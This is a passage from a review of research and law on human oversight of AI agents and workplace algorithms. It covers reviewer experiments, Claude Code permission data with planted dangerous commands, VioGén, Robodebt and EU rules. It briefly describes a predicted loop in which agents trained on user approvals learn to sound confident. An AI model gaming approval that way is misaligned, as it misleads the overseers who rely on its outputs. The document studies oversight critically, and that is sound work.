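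The table compares the five studies. Only the negotiation involved groups, and in none of them did an agent give anyone a job.

| Study | What people could do | Sample | Trust or confidence | Morale | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Edit the plan, control each step, or both | 248 | No clear change in trust; lower confidence | More effort and frustration | 54% right with neither, 56% with both |
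| Sabouri and colleagues | Question and change each step | 16 | More trust, according to interviews | More control and ownership | 53% of requirements met, against 50% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (last study) | Judge finished work with a linked checklist | 12 | More confidence, especially when wrong | Easier to navigate, but still overwhelming for some | 77% of verdicts right, against 73% |
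| Dissanayake and colleagues | Inspect, test and edit code | 36 | High confidence in flawed code | No result reported | 39% of silent flaws fixed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Revise advice, or hand over the move | 243, in 81 groups | More trust beforehand went with more use | Most popular choice was the adviser | Delegate best, but uncertain |

### Whether agents push people out of oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem will get worse with use. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. Agents add to this by producing more than anyone can read and by asking for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback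 loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and the agents learn to sound confident.

The experiments above support part of this argument by showing that people miss errors while believing they have checked. But each experiment lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people lose the ability to check. The programmers improved after feedback. For longer-term decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely on users' own accounts and on research into other kinds of AI use and automation, and the feedback loop is a prediction.

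They also answer three objections. People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but agents act rather than just return results. Better explanations and records would help, but they can't make a tired reviewer alert or teach an unskilled one what they need to know. Finally, AI that is better at doing what people want might seem to need no oversight, but users' needs can conflict. This last reply is especially relevant to teams, since even a flawless agent couldn't give the wall texts to both Priya and Tom.

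Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including having reviewers record their own view first, asking for approval only when it matters, rotating reviewers and having people regularly do the work without AI. An organisation could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The programming experiment did something similar, and people caught more errors after they saw their results. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the results against the reviewer.

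Herrmann (2026) makes a more optimistic case in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, though not as a direct reply. He accepts that people can't watch everything and argues that they shouldn't have to. Designers should make it easy to step in occasionally, for one case or a limited time, while the system stays ready to resume. For example, some truck drivers switch off an automatic brake assistant when cars cut in front of them, then forget to switch it back on. A button that paused it for a set time would solve this. If people keep making the same correction, he adds, the organisation should change the system permanently.

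Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels of mental effort. At the museum, the easiest would be putting Priya's assignment on hold, followed by changing it for this exhibition only. Changing the data or rules behind the plan takes more thought, as does experimenting with a change to see its effects. Changing how the system treats future cases is harder still. The most demanding interventions affect several connected decisions. Most changes to a team's plan do this, because someone else has to take the budget if Priya doesn't. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and didn't test them.

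His proposals make it easier to act once someone has seen a problem. The programmers could already edit every line of the code but had no reason to suspect it. So better controls won't be enough if the same reviewer still has to notice every error. In a team, the people affected often know things that the reviewer doesn't, so a button that lets Priya pause her own assignment while someone checks the accounts might achieve more than another approval step for the head of exhibitions. None of these studies compared the two.

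### What the guidelines for human-LLM teams leave out

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) offers 24 guidelines for the agent, the people working with it, the team's designer and the organisation. The guidelines came from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 papers, and 10 more experts then assessed whether they were relevant, clear and useful for generating ideas. The experts thought the guidelines could help teams avoid problems, but this process didn't measure whether teams that follow them work better.

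Researchers have tested designs similar to some of the guidelines, with mixed results. One guideline is to break down the task together. In He and colleagues' experiment, this helped when the agent's plan had a flaw that people could fix, but did harm when the plan was already right. Another is to make the agent's work transparent as it happens. PISTA did this and improved people's understanding, but it did not clearly improve their results.

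A third guideline is to use prompts to verify the agent's output. The programming experiment suggests that the wording of these prompts matters, because asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for often left silent flaws in place. Another guideline is to correct agents that stray from the team's goals, which assumes that people will notice when an agent strays.

Other guidelines, such as auditing teams periodically and helping them manage relationships between members, need studies of real colleagues that last longer than an hour or two. The 24 headings include feedback channels, but none mentions a right to refuse or appeal a decision. A museum could therefore collect Priya's comments through a feedback channel and still leave her with the budget.

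## Workplace records, surveys and legal duties

Employers have let staff overrule software for years, and a few have measured the results over months rather than in a single session. Most of the software was much simpler than an LLM, and the person who could overrule it was usually a manager or reviewer, like the head of exhibitions. People in Priya's position seldom appear in these records. Recent European laws give some of them a right to be told the reasons for a decision and to have it reviewed.

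### Managers who overruled stock software and hiring tests

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts that used a data-driven tool to make decisions about its products. The company let its merchants override the tool, since they might know things that weren't in the data. Overall, the overrides reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions by about 6%. However, the merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, and worse with mature or declining ones.

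Perhaps a newer product has too short a sales history for the tool to learn much from, so a merchant's knowledge of the trade matters more. If so, an employer could encourage overrides where the software has little relevant data. At the museum, that might mean decisions involving a new colleague or a kind of exhibition that is new to the museum.

Hiring managers don't seem to do any better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendations and could hire against them. An earlier version of the paper, which covers 131 of the firms' locations, reports that people stayed in their jobs about 15% longer once the firms used the test. But among managers with similar applicants, hires were worse for those who appeared to overrule the test more often. Hoffman and colleagues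 conclude that managers often overrule the test out of bias or error, and not only because they have information the test doesn't capture.

Managers chose how often to overrule the test, so those who did it most may have differed in other ways. Staying in a job is also only one sign of a good hire. Still, both studies found that overrides can make average results worse, as the earlier formula predicts when people spoil good decisions more often than they correct bad ones. Neither tool produced written arguments for its recommendations, as an LLM would. Such arguments might have prevented some of the bad overrides, but the experiment with GPT-4's reasons suggests that they would have prevented good ones too.

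### What people approve when a coding agent asks

The largest recent records come from software developers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Neither figure measures how well people judge. Most commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and someone may reject a sound plan because they changed their mind about what they want. To test people's judgment, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command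 appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The results also show how little the testers would have added to it:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check let it through | 6 | 110 |

With both safeguards in place, 89.6% of the dangerous commands would have been refused, compared with 89.0% with the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Cases that were hard for the software may also have been hard for people, so a human reviewer may not catch many of the cases an automated one misses.

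Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the article doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

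Experienced users of an AI agent approve fewer actions individually but interrupt it more often. An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Blockchain News reports that this figure was over 40% by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. These users may have stopped reading every request and started watching for trouble. They may also have taken on harder tasks that went wrong more often, and people who disliked the agent had probably quit before their 750th session. An employer who counted only approvals would miss the rise in interruptions and think that experienced users had abandoned oversight.

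In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The software now decides which actions a person needs to review. This probably suits coding, where a wrong command can delete a database. But the check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed at outside systems. Giving Priya the budget is none of these, so an agent that runs a team could make hundreds of questionable assignments without triggering the check.

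### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Spain's police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. An officer goes through a form with the woman and marks each risk factor as present or absent. A formula weights the answers and assigns one of five risk levels. Officers check on her from time to time at the lowest levels and may guard her house at the highest.

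The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), cites an audit which found that police officers followed the system in 95% of cases. The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says this may show trust in the tool but also gives reason to doubt that officers were judging for themselves. The audit appears to be *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, which investigates algorithms. Eticas had no access to the system's data and took the 95% figure from a 2014 study. Ten years after that study, officials gave a similar figure for a New York Times investigation, which appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

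The VioGén score predicted repeat attacks better than chance but left plenty of room for a well-informed officer to improve on it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that it scored between 0.658 and 0.8 on a standard measure of prediction. That is roughly the chance that a woman who is attacked again had a higher score than one who isn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Police may still have followed the score because they could not usually have done better themselves.

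The rules also pushed the figure up, because Eticas reports that officers could raise the level of risk but not lower it. An officer who thought the score was too high had to leave it unchanged, and this would be recorded as agreement. Officers also filled in the form, so an officer with a strong opinion could have influenced the score through the answers. In this report's terms, officers had input control as well as a one-way override, and the override rate does not measure input control.

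There is also evidence for the less flattering explanation. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. If they had simply agreed with the score, their workload should have made little difference.

Interior Ministry figures cited in the Star's report show that about 8% of women whom the system put at negligible risk, and 14% of those it put at low risk, reported being harmed again. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had been in one of these two groups. The two groups made up 87% of active cases in 2021, so they accounted for fewer of the deaths than they would have if the score were unrelated to risk. The deaths prove that a low score can be fatally wrong, but not that an attentive officer would have judged the risk better.

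The 95% also comes from an older system. Spain changed the formula in 2019, and *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (Spain's Interior Ministry, 2025) refers to a new protocol from 2025 for the system's successor, VioGén 2. Complaints about low scores continue. In March 2026, Madrid's regional government asked for a review because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four cases are too few to show whether the new scores are better or worse than the old ones.

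Planting errors, as Anthropic did, is a better test of whether reviewers are paying attention than the override rate. Airport security does this routinely, according to the EDPS. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. The museum could deliberately double-book a colleague in one plan in twenty. This would test only for mistakes that have a clear answer, which excludes questions such as whether Priya should have had the wall texts.

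### What stops reviewers from using their power

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that received different amounts of help. Advisers were allowed to change a person's category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

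Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when they didn't match. Employees were supposed to review the notices and, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, had both the power and the understanding to overrule the system. But management judged them against a target for the number they processed, so many notices went out without a proper check.

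The hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study may have overruled the test too often, while advisers in Poland could hardly overrule the algorithm at all. Incentives may explain much of this difference. A manager who hires a favourite benefits immediately and may never hear about the better applicant, whereas an adviser who moves a client into another category gets extra questions from the boss.

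Reviewers may also use their discretion to benefit the employer rather than the person affected. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI adjusted to reduce bias, and others from an unadjusted one. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The head of exhibitions might similarly override the AI to finish the exhibition on time, and leave Priya with the budget because she won't make a fuss.

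### Managers' worries and a redesign by the staff

Managers who are supposed to supervise these tools often say they can't follow them. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about "algorithmic management", software that does part of a manager's job. Nearly two-thirds of those who used it had at least one concern. The most common were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), that they couldn't follow the software's logic (27%), and that it didn't adequately protect workers' health (27%).

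The same managers mostly liked the tools. 60% thought their own decisions had improved, and some said they had gained autonomy. The OECD didn't survey workers, who might disagree. It also defined the tools very broadly, including software that only records working hours, so its headline finding that 90% of American managers work in firms with such tools is little evidence about LLMs.

Nearly 90% of managers said that their firm had some safeguard, most often written guidelines, and almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. The OECD acknowledges that more research is needed to establish whether these measures work. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD (TUAC), concludes from the same survey that the protections are inadequate. The survey supports this concern,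 since more than a quarter of managers can't explain decisions that they are presumably passing on to their staff. But it didn't measure how many workers are harmed where safeguards are missing.

The most encouraging evidence on consultation comes from the three German manufacturing firms mentioned earlier, where workers, managers and works council members agreed on a redesign of a simulated system. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) changed the simulation in ways that affected both productivity and job quality, so participants had to discuss a real trade-off.

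The group exercised this form of input control together, so nobody had to take a task off a colleague to benefit. But all three firms had a works council, which gives staff an established way to negotiate. A museum with five employees and no union couldn't count on the same result. Milanez calls for trials with more people, other industries and other countries.

### What European law requires

Three EU laws bear on decisions like these. All call for human oversight, as Baldini (2025) notes in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, but they differ in whom they cover and what the affected person can do.

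| Law | Decisions covered | Reasons owed | Who can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Fully automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | A human, whom the affected person can ask to step in |
| AI Act | Those made with "high-risk" systems, including many that hire, evaluate or assign tasks to workers | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request, if it affects the person significantly | The employer's trained overseer |
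| Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) | Those that delivery apps and other digital labour platforms make or support with automated systems | The main parameters in advance, and an explanation of a particular decision | A human reviewer at the platform, whom the worker can ask for a review |

The GDPR has applied since 2018, but its rules on automated decisions are easy to avoid formally. If the head of exhibitions signs the plan, the museum can argue that a person made the decision. The EDPS warns that a reviewer who accepts the output because a machine produced it has in effect left the decision to the machine. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An override rate doesn't show how strongly the head of exhibitions draws on the LLM's plan.

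The AI Act has more detailed rules about human reviewers. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, and disregard, override or stop them. Article 26 requires employers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

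If the museum were in the EU, its LLM could well count as high-risk, because it assigns tasks partly based on how people have worked before. Priya would then be entitled to know that the museum was using it. She would probably struggle to claim an explanation, since six weeks of bookkeeping is unlikely to threaten her fundamental rights. Even if she got one, Article 86 wouldn't give her a right to have the assignment changed.

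The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment, so the original date may change. The GDPR applies regardless of when these rules start.

The Platform Work Directive gives workers much stronger rights to challenge decisions, and it covers self-employed riders and drivers as well as employees. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use, what kinds of decisions these make and which factors matter most. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons for such a decision, or for a refusal to pay, by the day it takes effect. Workers can also ask for a review of a decision, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision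 violated their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

Two provisions address problems like those in Poland's job centres. Platforms must employ enough competent people to oversee the systems, and may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding a decision. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, with workers' representatives involved. These evaluations could reveal patterns that no individual worker can see.

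In this report's terms, the Directive gives workers an appeal and gives the platform's staff an override. No worker gets an override, and none of the three laws gives one to a team. A rider whose appeal fails has to go to court or to a regulator. The Directive doesn't cover the museum, which isn't a digital labour platform, so Priya would have fewer rights over an LLM that ran all her work than a courier has over an app that allocates deliveries.

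EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. Some had acted on the subject earlier. Since 2021, for example, Spain has required companies of all kinds to tell their works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. It is too early for evidence on how the Directive's rights affect workers' trust, morale or performance. Researchers could gather this evidence by comparing platforms in countries that adopted the rules at different times, if they start collecting data before the last countries adopt them.

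In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. Regulators have begun to fill in the details. In a checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where a system poses a high risk to people, and accepts lighter checks elsewhere. The law firm DLA Piper also recommends the checklist to companies as a way to find out whether their own oversight could work in practice.

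### Whether disclosure makes decisions fairer

The basic case for disclosure is that people can't contest what they don't know about. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed who had been through VioGén knew their own risk score. A woman may know that her husband has a weapon when the officer doesn't, but she can't say her score looks too low if nobody has told her the score.

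Disclosure can also be useful when no individual complains. Workers who see only their own pay, like the players in the Minecraft experiment, can't compare it with anyone else's, but a union or labour inspector with figures for the whole workforce could. A manager who has to explain a decision must first find out how the software reached it.

The objection is that an employer can fully disclose an unfair rule and keep applying it. Telling riders that the app ranks them by how many orders they accept doesn't make the ranking fair to a rider who turned some down to look after a sick child. Disclosure may help the employer if workers who have read the rule feel that they agreed to it. There is little evidence for this, although explaining the rule on the simulated work platform may have made workers less likely to refuse tasks.

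Explanations can also mislead the people meant to supervise AI systems. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients with the help of machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An employer could meet a duty to explain by providing this kind of explanation.

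These objections are good reasons not to rely on disclosure alone, but they don't show that workers would be better off without it. A rider who knows the rule about accepted orders can at least argue against it, and the Directive gives the rider a person to raise it with. Disclosure helps workers most when they can also enforce a correction, and least when the employer can treat giving notice as all it has to do.

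LLMs also make it harder to comply with the Directive, which requires platforms to name the main parameters of their systems and how much each one matters. A platform can look these up if it uses a formula. If an LLM assigns deliveries, the platform could ask it for a list, but the tests of hidden bias suggest that the list might omit something that affected the decisions. Running such tests on its own assignments would give the platform a more reliable list but take more work, and a regulator who didn't ask how the platform had produced its list might not be able to tell which method it had used.
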